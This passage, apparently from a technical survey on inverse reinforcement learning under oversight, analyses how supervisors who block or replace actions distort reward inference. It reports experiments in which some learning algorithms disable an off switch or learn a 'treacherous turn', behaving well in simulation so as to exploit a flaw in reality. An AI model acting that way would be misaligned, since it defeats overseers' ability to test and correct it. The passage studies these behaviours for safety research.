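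Suppose the designer does not know about the lock and fits the ordinary model with all three actions. After 1,000 visits without a ward trip, the 95% upper limit on the ward's share is about 0.003 (three divided by the number of visits). The designer concludes that the robot values the detour above the ward by at least log(0.33/0.003) = 4.7 units of σ. After 10,000 such visits, this lower bound rises to 7.0. The true difference is −1.95, so the estimate has the wrong sign and moves further from the truth with more visits.

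The mistake can also affect predictions beyond the junction. Many IRL methods describe rewards as weighted sums of features, and a designer using one of them might attribute the missing ward trips to a dislike of passing close to people. The inferred reward would then predict that the robot avoids crowded corridors throughout the hospital, including those that nobody locked.

### Assuming the wrong choice set

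Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study the general form of this mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, flashy packaging keeps a shopper from noticing the cheaper peanuts, so the shopper buys the expensive ones. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Their robot learns from a person's choices, whereas the designer of an overseen agent learns from the agent's choices.

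They classify errors by how the real choice set differs from the one the learner assumes, and by whether the best option is in the real set, the assumed set, or both. The best option is the one that the chooser's reward function scores highest across the two sets.

| Class | Best option | Assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In both sets | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | In both sets | Too large | −0.04 |
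| A3 | In both sets | Omits real options and adds unavailable ones | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only in the assumed set | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | Only in the assumed set | Omits real options and adds unavailable ones | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because an assumed set that only leaves options out cannot contain one the chooser lacked. Freedman and colleagues also exclude cases in which the chooser picks something outside the assumed set, since the learner can tell from such a choice that its assumptions are wrong. A designer who ignores a mask assumes too large a set. The error is in class B2 if the mask blocked the agent's best option, and in A2 if it blocked an inferior one.

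The regret figures come from simulations in four gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares. The reward function had weights for lava, reaching the goal and each step taken. For each class and each gridworld, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of real and assumed choice sets, giving 24 cases per class. A simulated human gave the best demonstration in the real set. The learner inferred the reward once with the real set and once with the assumed one, and planned a policy from each result. Regret is the true return of the first policy minus that of the second, so it is negative when the wrong assumption helps.

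The median regret was 0 in every class, because the error was usually too small to change the policy. The means differ because of a few bad cases. The largest regret in B3 was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3.

B3 is much worse because the chooser's pick can be the worst option in the assumed set. Suppose a robot ranks the ward above the detour and the detour above waiting, but staff have locked the ward, so it takes the detour. A designer who assumes all three options were open concludes that the robot prefers the detour to waiting, which is true, and to the ward, which is false. This is B2, and the true comparison partly makes up for the false one. If the log records only movements and the designer therefore overlooks waiting, the error is in B3, and only the false comparison remains. In one of the gridworld examples, the human's best available path was the longest in the learner's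 assumed set and crossed the most lava. The learner inferred that the human wanted long paths and lava, when the true reward penalised both.

Freedman and colleagues tested a more lifelike restriction in a fifth gridworld. The human considered only paths that end at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal", while the learner treated the goal as one feature among several. The learner's set of possible paths therefore included one that avoided the lava, but the human's did not, so the human demonstrated a long path through some lava. The learner's error has the same structure as overlooking a locked door. The regret was 0.666. The entropy change, which is the entropy of the correct belief minus that of the mistaken one, was −0.614, so the learner was wrong and also less certain than it should have been.

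The zero medians should not reassure a designer much, because each simulated learner saw only one demonstration, whereas the hospital log repeats the same misleading choice at every visit and the designer counts each one as new evidence.

Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if any pair of real and assumed choice sets is as likely as the same pair swapped, and the chooser would pick the same option from either set. Let R(C, c) be the true return of a learner that assumes choice set C and observes choice c. If the real set is X and the assumed set is Y, the regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c). If the sets are swapped, it is R(Y, c) − R(X, c). The two cases are equally likely, so the regrets cancel on average. This is why the means for A1 and A2 in the table mirror each other exactly.

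Systematic blocking need not meet either condition. A designer who overlooks a mask always assumes the agent has too many options, so the errors don't cancel out. And when the mask blocks the agent's best option, it changes the agent's choice from the ward to the detour. If the mask blocks only inferior options, the choice stays the same and the error may even help, as in A2, because the designer infers a dislike that the agent really has. But an overseer has little reason to block an action the agent would not have taken, so B2 is more likely.

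Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. With an overseen agent, a designer who follows this advice can still run into B2. Storing a list of the permitted actions avoids both B classes, but the value of the blocked action remains unknown.

### Inferring the ban

If nobody stored the list, the designer could try to infer it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the usual problem round: they take the reward function as given and look for the constraints that best explain the behaviour. A constraint is a set C of state-action pairs that the agent cannot use. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a whole trajectory ξ is

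P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ uses nothing in C, and 0 otherwise,

where R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that C permits. To make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible, C must not forbid any of them and must make Z(C) as small as it can. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most behaviour that the reward function predicts and the log lacks.

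Suppose the designer knows that the robot on its own would enter the ward on 70% of its visits to the junction, and the log shows ten visits without a ward trip. A ban on the ward makes each of these logged visits 1/0.3 times as probable, so together they favour a ban by about 170,000 to one. If the designer knows instead that the robot would enter the ward 1% of the time, the same ten visits favour a ban by only 1.1 to one. All the evidence for a ban comes from the difference between the log and what the known reward predicts. The designer could also use that difference to tell whether the overseer was masking or replacing actions, since in the 70% case the known reward predicts detours on a third of visits under masking and on four fifths under replacement.

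Scobee and Sastry describe two sources for the known reward. It can be a generic objective, such as reaching the goal quickly, or it can be learned with ordinary IRL from behaviour recorded before the constraint existed. They used the second method to learn a reward from people crossing an empty space, then detected an obstacle from the routes people took later. A hospital could use the same method if it kept the robot's log from before the supervisor started work.

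The method has trouble with inconsistent overseers. A single recorded ward trip rules out a ban on the ward, so the method would find no ban even if the supervisor stopped nine ward trips in ten. Later work allows soft constraints, which limit the expected total of some cost and tolerate occasional violations.

Knowing the reward does not determine the constraint either. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call the problem ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. One trivial solution is to forbid everything the expert never did. The usual remedy is to prefer the smallest set of forbidden state-action pairs that explains the behaviour. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that searching all combinations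 for that set is intractable. Its method instead learns the probability that each action in each state is safe, meaning within the distribution of the demonstrations. By that standard, a ward the robot never enters is unsafe whether it is locked or the robot dislikes it.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user set a confidence level and returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. The constraint is very strict when there are few demonstrations and loosens as more arrive. Erring towards strictness is sensible for keeping a new agent safe, but when the aim is to learn what an agent wants, an overly strict constraint makes actions the agent dislikes look forbidden.

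An observer who has a record of the agent's proposed actions can use it in place of a known reward. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that carry furniture together, where one knows of an obstacle and another does not. Each robot's safety filter replaces its nominal control with the closest one that keeps the safety margin from shrinking too fast. An observer who knows both controls, the robot's position, the filter's rule and the obstacle's size can infer where the obstacle is. The direction of the correction shows the direction of the obstacle, and the position where the robot ends up determines the distance. If the obstacle is round and the robot can steer in every direction, a single correction is enough to locate the obstacle uniquely. The observer doesn't need to model why the robot wanted to go that way. But the filter must have intervened,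 so a robot that never heads for the obstacle provides no evidence about it.

### A ban and a penalty

Most logs include neither a known reward nor a record of the actions the agent proposed, so the designer has to infer the reward and the constraint together. For example, two robots might always take the permitted route with the lowest total penalty. The first is banned from the ward, though its reward function has no penalty for entering it. The second is allowed anywhere, but its reward function gives a penalty of 10 for entering the ward. The route through the ward has no other penalties for either robot.

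| | Detour costs 3 | Detour costs 12 | Detour costs 3, ban lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned robot | Detour | Detour | Ward |
| Penalised robot | Detour | Ward | Detour |

If the detour always reduces reward by 3, the two logs are identical. They fit any penalty above 3 for entering the ward, and they also fit a ban combined with any reward for entering it, from strongly positive to strongly negative. More visits to the same junction would not show which explanation is right. The right-hand column matters most to a designer who plans to run the robot without its supervisor, because one robot would then go straight through the ward and the other would keep taking the detour.

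In principle, noise in the robot's choices helps a little in telling a penalty from a ban. When the detour costs 3, a Boltzmann robot with σ = 1 and a penalty of 10 enters the ward on about 0.09% of visits, whereas a banned robot never enters. But a log of 1,000 visits would still have a 40% chance of containing no entries. When the detour costs 12, the penalised robot enters on 88% of visits, and a handful of entries would be enough to tell the two apart. Varying the environment like this is one of the main ways to separate an agent's reward from its oversight.

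The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a similar example to show how constraints and penalties generalise differently. The shortest path earns 10 and passes through a state that the expert avoids, while the second-shortest earns 9. Either a ban on that state or a penalty of slightly more than 1 would explain the avoidance. If the second path earned a little less, the penalised agent would go through the state, but the constrained agent would still avoid it. The survey reports that constraint-inference algorithms assume observable rewards to make the constraints identifiable. For an overseen agent, those rewards are what the designer is trying to infer.

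### When the designer knows the constraint

A designer who knows exactly what the overseer forbids is better off, but still cannot determine the reward from the log. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) analyses agents that maximise reward subject to known limits on expected costs. Its simplest example has one state and two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. With σ = 1, an unconstrained Boltzmann agent would choose the better action 88% of the time, but a constraint limits the agent to choosing it 75% of the time, and it does so exactly that often. Ordinary IRL infers a reward difference of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 instead of 2. Once the designer accounts for the constraint, every difference of 1.10 or more fits the log, because raising the reward of an action already at its limit does not change the agent's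 behaviour.

They prove that this holds generally. When a constraint binds, the designer can add shaping terms and any non-negative multiple of that constraint's cost to the reward, and the observed behaviour stays optimal. Ordinary IRL ignores the constraint, so it makes the restricted action look less attractive than it is. How much the designer learns depends on the cap. A cap of 1% in the two-action example would show only that the reward difference is at least log(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6. As the cap approaches zero, this lower bound falls without limit. Under a complete ban, the logged actions place no bound on the blocked action's reward, as with the locked door.

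Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then ask when an inferred reward will still predict the agent's behaviour after the transition probabilities or the constraints change. If it must do so for all small changes to the transitions and for any constraint threshold, including none, the designer must have recovered the agent's reward up to an added constant.

They give a sufficient condition for recovering the reward exactly. The designer considers only rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features, and no nonzero sum of these features may equal a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs. In the hospital, the constraint cost is the number of ward trips, so the condition fails if "enters the ward" is also a feature of the robot's possible reward. To satisfy the condition, the designer would have to assume that the robot neither likes nor dislikes the ward itself, which is what the designer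 wanted to find out.

Their experiment shows that ignoring the constraints can produce a reward that works poorly once the constraints are removed. In a grid of 36 cells, an expert sought two rewarding cells while limits restricted its time in two marked areas. The learners received the expert's exact visit frequencies, so there was no sampling error. One learner ignored the constraints and could assign a reward to any cell. Its policy fell short of the expert's return by only 0.010 with the constraints in force, but the shortfall was 0.59 with them removed. A second learner also ignored the constraints but could reward only cells on the boundary. Its shortfall was larger with the constraints (0.10) and smaller without them (0.29). The first learner, being more flexible, had fitted the constrained behaviour more closely by building the constraints into the reward. A third learner was given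 the constraints and used only boundary rewards, which satisfied the condition on features. It recovered the reward almost perfectly and had practically no shortfall in either setting.

### Inferring reward and constraint together

Methods that infer both a reward and a constraint need some assumption to decide how much of the behavior each one explains. Liu and colleagues describe several such methods. Liu and Zhu's method learns one reward function and one constraint function from complete trajectories. Infinitely many pairs would fit, so it requires both functions to be linear in given features, which makes the constraint unique for any given reward. Jang and colleagues split a learned reward into a task part, built from features chosen in advance, and a remainder that they treat as the constraint. Their method therefore treats the robot's avoidance of the ward as a dislike if the designer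 listed the ward among the task features, and as a ban otherwise.

Syed Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use differences between agents to infer which states are forbidden. Their reasoning is that a state avoided by agents with different preferences is more likely to be forbidden than a state avoided by one agent. They assume that several kinds of expert have different preferences but face the same hard constraints, and that nobody has labelled which expert produced which trajectory. Their algorithm repeatedly sorts the trajectories into groups, fits a reward to each group, and adds forbidden states. It considers only states that no expert visited, and adds one if forbidding it makes the trajectories of all the groups together sufficiently more probable.

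They tested it in a small gridworld with ten trajectories from an expert that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks, both of which had to keep off the water. The algorithm correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither expert had any reason to cross. This is the reverse of the mistake about the locked ward, because the algorithm treated a lack of interest as a prohibition. Several hospital robots under one supervisor would provide the variety of preferences that the method needs, but if none of them ever had a delivery for the laundry, the algorithm might infer that the supervisor had forbidden it.

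## How the agent's response to overrides changes what its behaviour shows

The overseer acts only after the agent has proposed something, but it can still influence later proposals. A designer with a complete record of the proposals can therefore ignore the overseer only if the agent would have made the same ones without it. An agent that learns under supervision receives the rewards of executed actions. Depending on its learning algorithm, it may ignore the interference, steer towards situations where the overseer interferes less, or propose whatever the overseer will allow. This means the same proposal can be evidence for quite different rewards.

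### What each algorithm learns

Langlois and Everitt trace these differences to the equation each algorithm solves. In an ordinary MDP, several equations have the best policy as their solution, so the choice between them hardly matters. Once a modification rule P_A can change the agent's actions, the equations have different solutions.

The most direct objective is reward maximisation:

π_RM = argmax over π of E[Σ γᵗRₜ | the agent's policy is π].

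Algorithms of this kind, such as evolution strategies and genetic algorithms, try out whole policies, add up the reward that each one earns and keep the better ones. Overrides change the totals, so they change which policies are kept. Proposition 1 states that a policy satisfies this objective if and only if it is optimal for the MAMDP, which includes the overseer.

Q-learning solves the Bellman optimality equation instead:

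Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

and then picks the action with the highest Q. The rule P_A does not appear in it. The equation values each action as if it took effect, and assumes that the best action in the next state will take effect too. By Proposition 2, its solution is the optimal policy of the underlying MDP, the one with no overseer. If the agent proposes c and the overseer executes b, Q-learning updates its estimate for b and leaves its estimate for c alone, so the override never counts against the proposal.

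Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the current policy takes next. Under a modification rule, "takes next" has two meanings. Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the agent's policy π:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π(· | s′).

Proposition 3 shows that this has the same solution as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa draws a′ from P_A(· | π, s′), so it uses the action that actually took effect. By Proposition 4, for any given policy, the resulting Q is the true action value in the underlying MDP when the executed policy governs every later step, so it accounts for later overrides. But the agent still chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a), which is the value of a if it takes effect now, so it ignores any override at the current step.

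| Algorithm | Accounts for later overrides | Accounts for the present override |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

The equations for empirical Sarsa sometimes have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, the overseer changes action 3 to action 2 only if the policy selects action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy sometimes selects other actions, action 3 looks best. Once it always selects action 3, the overseer changes the action and action 3 looks worse than action 1. A log of such an agent would record the behaviour of a policy that never settled, whereas IRL assumes a single underlying policy.

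Langlois and Everitt credit Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong with a similar result from 2016, about interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa called Safe Sarsa ignore these interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt's Proposition 2 extends the finding about Q-learning to any modification rule, including rules that depend on the whole policy. Jan Leike and colleagues later saw the same difference between Q-learning and Sarsa in experiments. They suspected that it arose because Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it evaluates the policy it is following, while Q-learning is off-policy and need not do so. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but learns the same behaviour as Q-learning. A designer who wants to know how an agent responds to overrides therefore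 has to check which action its learning update uses.

The convergence proofs also assume that every action takes effect in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who replaces every ward trip violates this assumption. In a table-based Q-learner, the estimate for the ward then stays at its initial value. The robot may therefore propose the ward at every visit or at none, regardless of the reward it would get there.

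### One reward, three records

The Simulation-Oversight environment shows how differently these agents can behave. The agent first chooses between simulation and reality, but 10% of the time it is placed in the one it did not choose. As before, completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, and an abort earns −3 in either. The agent can abort in both places, and the supervisor forces an abort in reality if the agent's policy is to exploit the flaw in simulation.

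Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for ten million steps. Each algorithm's 100 runs all ended in the same policy, which chose the action shown below with over 99% probability in every state. The expected returns are calculated here from the payoffs. The last row shows an honest policy for comparison.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | Proposed in reality | Executed in reality | Expected return |
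|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | Abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | Abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Complete | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

The Q-learner reaches reality nine times in ten and gets −3 there. One time in ten it ends up in simulation and gets 1, so its expected return is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. However, it estimates the value of choosing reality as 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Experience does not correct this estimate, because the supervisor's aborts lower only the value of aborting. During training the agent picks a random action 10% of the time, so its policy exploits in simulation with a probability of about 0.93. The supervisor therefore allows roughly one in fifteen real actions, and when an allowed action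 is an exploit, the agent earns the full 3.

Empirical Sarsa also assigns a value of 3 to exploiting in reality once it is there. But its estimate for choosing reality is −2.6 because it includes the coming abort. Its estimate for simulation is higher, at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, so it stays in simulation. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest return, which completes the task in simulation and exploits in reality, but needed orders of magnitude more training data than the others. The other three algorithms began with the honest policy because of the order in which the software broke ties, then switched to policies that earned less. Someone using a log from early in their training would likely infer yet another reward.

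There are six possible outcomes, one for each of three actions in two places. If a designer assumes that the agent freely chose the executed actions to maximise its reward, then the action taken in each place must be the best one there, and the first choice shows which place has the better best outcome.

- From the Q-learner's record, the designer infers that aborting in reality is the best of the six outcomes. Its true reward is −3, the lowest there is.
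- From the empirical Sarsa record, exploiting in simulation appears to be the best outcome, and aborting appears better than either completing or exploiting in reality.
- From the evolution strategies record, exploiting in reality appears to be the best outcome, which is correct, but completing appears better than exploiting in simulation, which is false.

All three agents trained on the same reward function, yet each inferred reward fits its record perfectly.

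Using the proposed actions corrects the first error completely. The Q-learner proposes to go to reality and to exploit in both simulation and reality, which matches how its reward function ranks the outcomes. For empirical Sarsa, the proposals correct the ranking within reality, but the first choice still implies that the best outcome in simulation is better than the best one in reality, when their true rewards are 1 and 3 respectively. For evolution strategies, the proposals change nothing because the supervisor never intervened. There are no overrides to flag, and the proposed actions are the same as the executed ones. An agent that preferred to complete the task in simulation would have left the same log.

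Langlois and Everitt call this last policy a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well during testing so that it can misbehave when the stakes are higher. They argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their poor returns, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the overseer. The argument also applies to reward inference if the log includes the actions the agent proposed. If the log contains only executed actions, the Q-learner's record is the most misleading of the three.

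Sometimes the executed actions are better evidence of the rewards than the proposed ones. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent chooses among three arms with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The modification rule executes arm a with probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), where π(a) is the probability that the policy proposes it, so the arms proposed least often are executed most often. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always propose the first arm and earn −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies proposes the arms with probabilities of 0.02, 0.33 and 0.65 and earns 0.55. Its proposals rank the arms in reverse order of reward, while its executed actions, with probabilities of about 0.65, 0.26 and 0.10, rank them correctly. For Q-learning, the executed actions are the misleading ones, because the best arm is executed only 2% of the time.

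### When the rule depends on the whole policy

The earlier method of recovering proposals, which inverts a matrix K, treats K as a fact about the supervisor. In Simulation-Oversight it is partly a fact about the agent. Let x be the probability that the policy exploits in simulation. In reality, the executed shares are

π_exec(Exploit) = (1 − x) π(Exploit),
π_exec(Complete) = (1 − x) π(Complete),
π_exec(Abort) = (1 − x) π(Abort) + x.

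At x = 0 the matrix K is the identity, and at x = 1 all its columns are the same, because every proposal becomes an abort. With the same supervisor, evolution strategies produced the first case and Q-learning produced the second. A designer who had measured K with one agent therefore could not use it for another agent, or for the same agent after more training.

Knowing the supervisor's rule helps only if the designer can also find x. That is easy in this environment, because the supervisor changes nothing in simulation and the 10% slip guarantees some visits there. The designer can read x from the simulation entries and then invert K for any x below 1. Without those entries, the log would narrow x only to a range. For example, if the executed shares in reality were 0.3 for completing, 0.3 for exploiting and 0.4 for aborting, x could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and the proposed share of exploiting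 anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. A supervisor who inspects a neural network's hidden activations would be even harder to model, because the quantity that determines each override never appears in a log of actions.

A designer can sometimes recover the agent's proposals even when the override rule depends on the policy. The rule in the three-armed experiment is nonlinear, so no fixed matrix describes it, but a designer who knows the formula can recover the proposals exactly by taking logarithms of the executed shares. The problem in Simulation-Oversight is that the rule at one place depends on behaviour at another. With evolution strategies, when x = 0 the designer can recover the proposals exactly, but this doesn't help because training selected those proposals for passing the supervisor's test.

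### Off switches and whisky

Langlois and Everitt also ran the four algorithms on two small gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. In Off-Switch, an agent walking to a goal has to cross a square where, half the time, a supervisor stops it for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by first taking a detour to press a button that disables the switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Walking over the bottle earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action, usually one that leads away from the goal, replaces the agent's own 90% of the time.

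| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa, evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what one would want in both. An algorithm that accounts for later overrides avoids the whisky for the same reason that it disables the switch. (Virtual Sarsa was unstable in Off-Switch, where individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies.)

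Someone inferring a reward from these records could misread either kind of agent. They could wrongly conclude from Empirical Sarsa's detour to the button that pressing it is rewarded, and from its path round the bottle that whisky has a negative reward, when the reward is positive. The Q-learner's executed actions suggest that the goal stops being rewarding once the agent has drunk the whisky, although the actions it proposes after drinking still head towards the goal.

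Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can get the desired behaviour in both gridworlds by choosing which action the learning algorithm observes in each. If it observes the agent's own action before the whisky's effect, the random stumbling becomes part of how the environment responds to that action, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. This works only if the modification depends on nothing but the policy's action probabilities in the current state. A designer who later reads the log therefore needs to know which action was stored in the update, not just that the agent was trained with Q-learning. If the programmer stored the proposed action instead of the executed one, the agent learns to account for its overseer.

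### Agents trained through a filter

Many safety systems make this choice deliberately. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* makes the filter φ part of the environment, as described earlier, so the agent learns in a "filtered MDP" with

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The main theorem assumes the least restrictive filter possible and has three parts. First, every trajectory during training stays in the safe set. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered MDP. Third, if a policy's value is within ε of the best possible in the filtered MDP, then the policy run through the same filter is within ε of the best policy that never violates safety. In tests on a simulated car, a filter that checks each proposed action by simulating ahead allowed no violations over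 five runs on either of two tasks, and the trained policies earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones.

The filter therefore costs the agent nothing in the long run, but it costs the designer information. Suppose φ turns both a and a′ into b. Then r_φ(s, a) = r(s, b) = r_φ(s, a′), and both proposals lead to the same distribution of next states. Whatever the agent does afterwards,

Q_φ(s, a) = Q_φ(s, a′).

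The agent has no reason to prefer either proposal. The theorem holds however a reward-maximising agent breaks the tie, even if it always or never proposes the unsafe action. A Boltzmann agent proposes the two equally often. A log of proposals therefore can't be used to rank these actions, although it was the most informative record for the Q-learner in Simulation-Oversight.

The hospital robot illustrates the size of the effect, again with made-up numbers and with the values of what follows each action held fixed. When it ignores the supervisor, the robot proposes waiting, the detour and the ward with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. If it instead learned through a supervisor who always turns the ward into the detour, the value of proposing the ward would fall to that of the detour, and the probabilities would become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The designer would infer that the robot is indifferent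 between the ward and the detour, although its reward function puts the ward 1.95 units of σ ahead.

The executed log is off in a different way. It shows waiting and the detour at 0.5 each, as if the robot were indifferent between those two, because two proposals now lead to the detour. In general, if n proposals end in action i and m in action j, the executed log-odds are

log [π_exec(i) / π_exec(j)] = [Q(s, i) − Q(s, j)]/σ + log(n/m).

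Subtracting log(n/m) corrects the comparison. For the detour over waiting, this gives 0 − log 2 = −0.69, the robot's true log-odds.

The robot's proposals reveal more about its preference if the supervisor sometimes lets it through the ward. If the supervisor replaces the ward with probability r, the value of proposing it is (1 − r)Q(s, c) + rQ(s, b), so the ward's advantage over the detour shrinks by a factor of 1 − r. At r = 0.9, the advantage falls from 1.95 units to 0.19, and the share of visits on which the robot proposes the ward falls from 70% to 29%. A designer who knows both the rate and how the robot learned can multiply the estimated advantage by ten to correct for this, which also multiplies the sampling error by ten. A designer who knows the rate but assumes that the robot ignores overrides will correctly infer how often it proposes the ward, but will underestimate its preference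 for the ward tenfold.

Current methods for large systems train in this way. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a humanoid robot whose learned filter adds a correction to each proposed movement. They train the robot's task policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that raises the probability of actions followed by better returns than expected. The update compares how likely the old and new policies are to propose the movement, but scores that proposal by the return the filtered movement earned. The task reward has no safety term. On a walking task with a 29-joint robot, the method reached a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the return of a policy without a filter.

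The indifference result applies to such a robot only approximately, since the filter is a neural network trained to stay close to the proposal while keeping predicted harm low. It may turn two unsafe proposals into different movements, and any remaining difference in the proposals' values partly reflects the filter's errors. The filter also keeps learning alongside the policy, so proposals from different stages of training were responses to different filters, although Zhang and colleagues hold the filter fixed during each policy update. Other policy-gradient agents may also treat their overseers differently. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on the three-armed experiment. Unlike their other algorithms, it proposed the first two arms about equally often, and they left the explanation to future work.

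### Separating the reward from the planner

In each of these examples, behaviour results from a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. The planner includes how the agent responds to overrides. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the reward function from the planner, even if we prefer the simplest explanation. For example, an agent that maximises R behaves exactly like one that minimises −R, and the second description is hardly longer than the first.

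The evolution strategies agent's recorded behaviour in Simulation-Oversight has at least two explanations of this sort. The agent may have the true reward function and have adapted to the supervisor, or it may ignore the supervisor and have a reward for completing the task in simulation. The second explanation is, if anything, simpler, because it needs no account of the supervisor. If retrained without a supervisor, only the first kind of agent would exploit in simulation.

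The designer of an artificial agent has an advantage over someone studying a person, because the training code is often available. If the code shows that the agent learned by Q-learning on executed actions, the designer can use Proposition 2 to identify the planner without appealing to simplicity. The advantage is smaller for large systems trained in several ways and for agents that somebody else built.

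A designer who gets the planner wrong can easily infer the wrong reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that nearly all standard models of behaviour fail when the designer assumes the wrong transition probabilities. The proof uses rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the action. Moving reward between the possible next states does not change behaviour as long as the expected reward stays the same. But expected reward depends on the transition probabilities, so two rewards that are equivalent in the real environment may not be equivalent in the one the designer assumed.

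An overseer creates this situation. Suppose two robots have learned that the supervisor turns back nine ward trips in ten, and both value proposing the detour at 3. The first robot values entering the ward at 10 and being turned back at 0. The second values both at 1. Proposing the ward is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 to the first robot and 1 to the second, so both propose the detour. A designer who leaves the supervisor out of the transition probabilities infers the same reward for both. But without the supervisor, the first robot would do best by entering the ward and the second by taking the detour, so the inferred reward is wrong for at least one of them.

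*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to cases where the designer judges the inferred reward under yet another set of transition probabilities, such as those of a new building. Both papers prove a parallel result for the discount factor, which applies to any model that shaping leaves unchanged, such as the Boltzmann model. This result matters for emergency stops. If a supervisor ends the run with a probability of 5% at each step and no reward follows, an agent that accounts for the stops discounts the future by 0.95γ. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.94, so a designer who assumes 0.99 has the wrong model. But 0.99 would be right for a Q-learner that updates only on executed actions and does not count the stop as a transition.

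These theorems require the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. The 2022 paper adds that if the assumed dynamics are nearly right, the inferred reward's optimal policies will presumably be similar to the true ones. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the error in the reward passes a given threshold. It concludes that even very mild misspecification can produce very large errors, and leaving out a supervisor who changes nine ward trips in ten is more than mild misspecification.

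One response is to infer the planner as well. The method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, which estimates how people imagine a system to work, suits overseen agents because Langlois and Everitt's propositions are in effect statements about imagined systems. A Q-learner acts optimally for a world without an overseer, and a reward maximiser for the world as it is. The paper even offers a version in which the imagined result of an action a is a mixture of the real results of other actions:

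T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a_int) f(a_int | s, a), with the sum over intended actions a_int.

The weights f have the same form as a modification rule. In the paper, they describe a user's misunderstanding of the controls, but they could equally describe what an agent has learned to expect from its overseer.

The method needs tasks whose rewards the designer already knows. The paper uses several because behaviour on a single task would fit an imagined world in which every action leads straight to the best possible state. The method can in principle work without known rewards, but the dynamics were then usually too difficult to learn. In a simulated gridworld, a rival method that inferred the rewards and the imagined dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than learning the dynamics first. The paper attributes this to the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

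The same paper tested its method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The inferred dynamics had a slower game speed than the real ones, which matches the players' habit of acting as though gravity were weaker than it was. The system then replaced each player's input with an action chosen to produce the result the player seemed to expect. With these overrides, players' agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. So an agent's proposed action is only evidence of what the agent wants, and an override can sometimes match that more closely.

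### Changing the override rule

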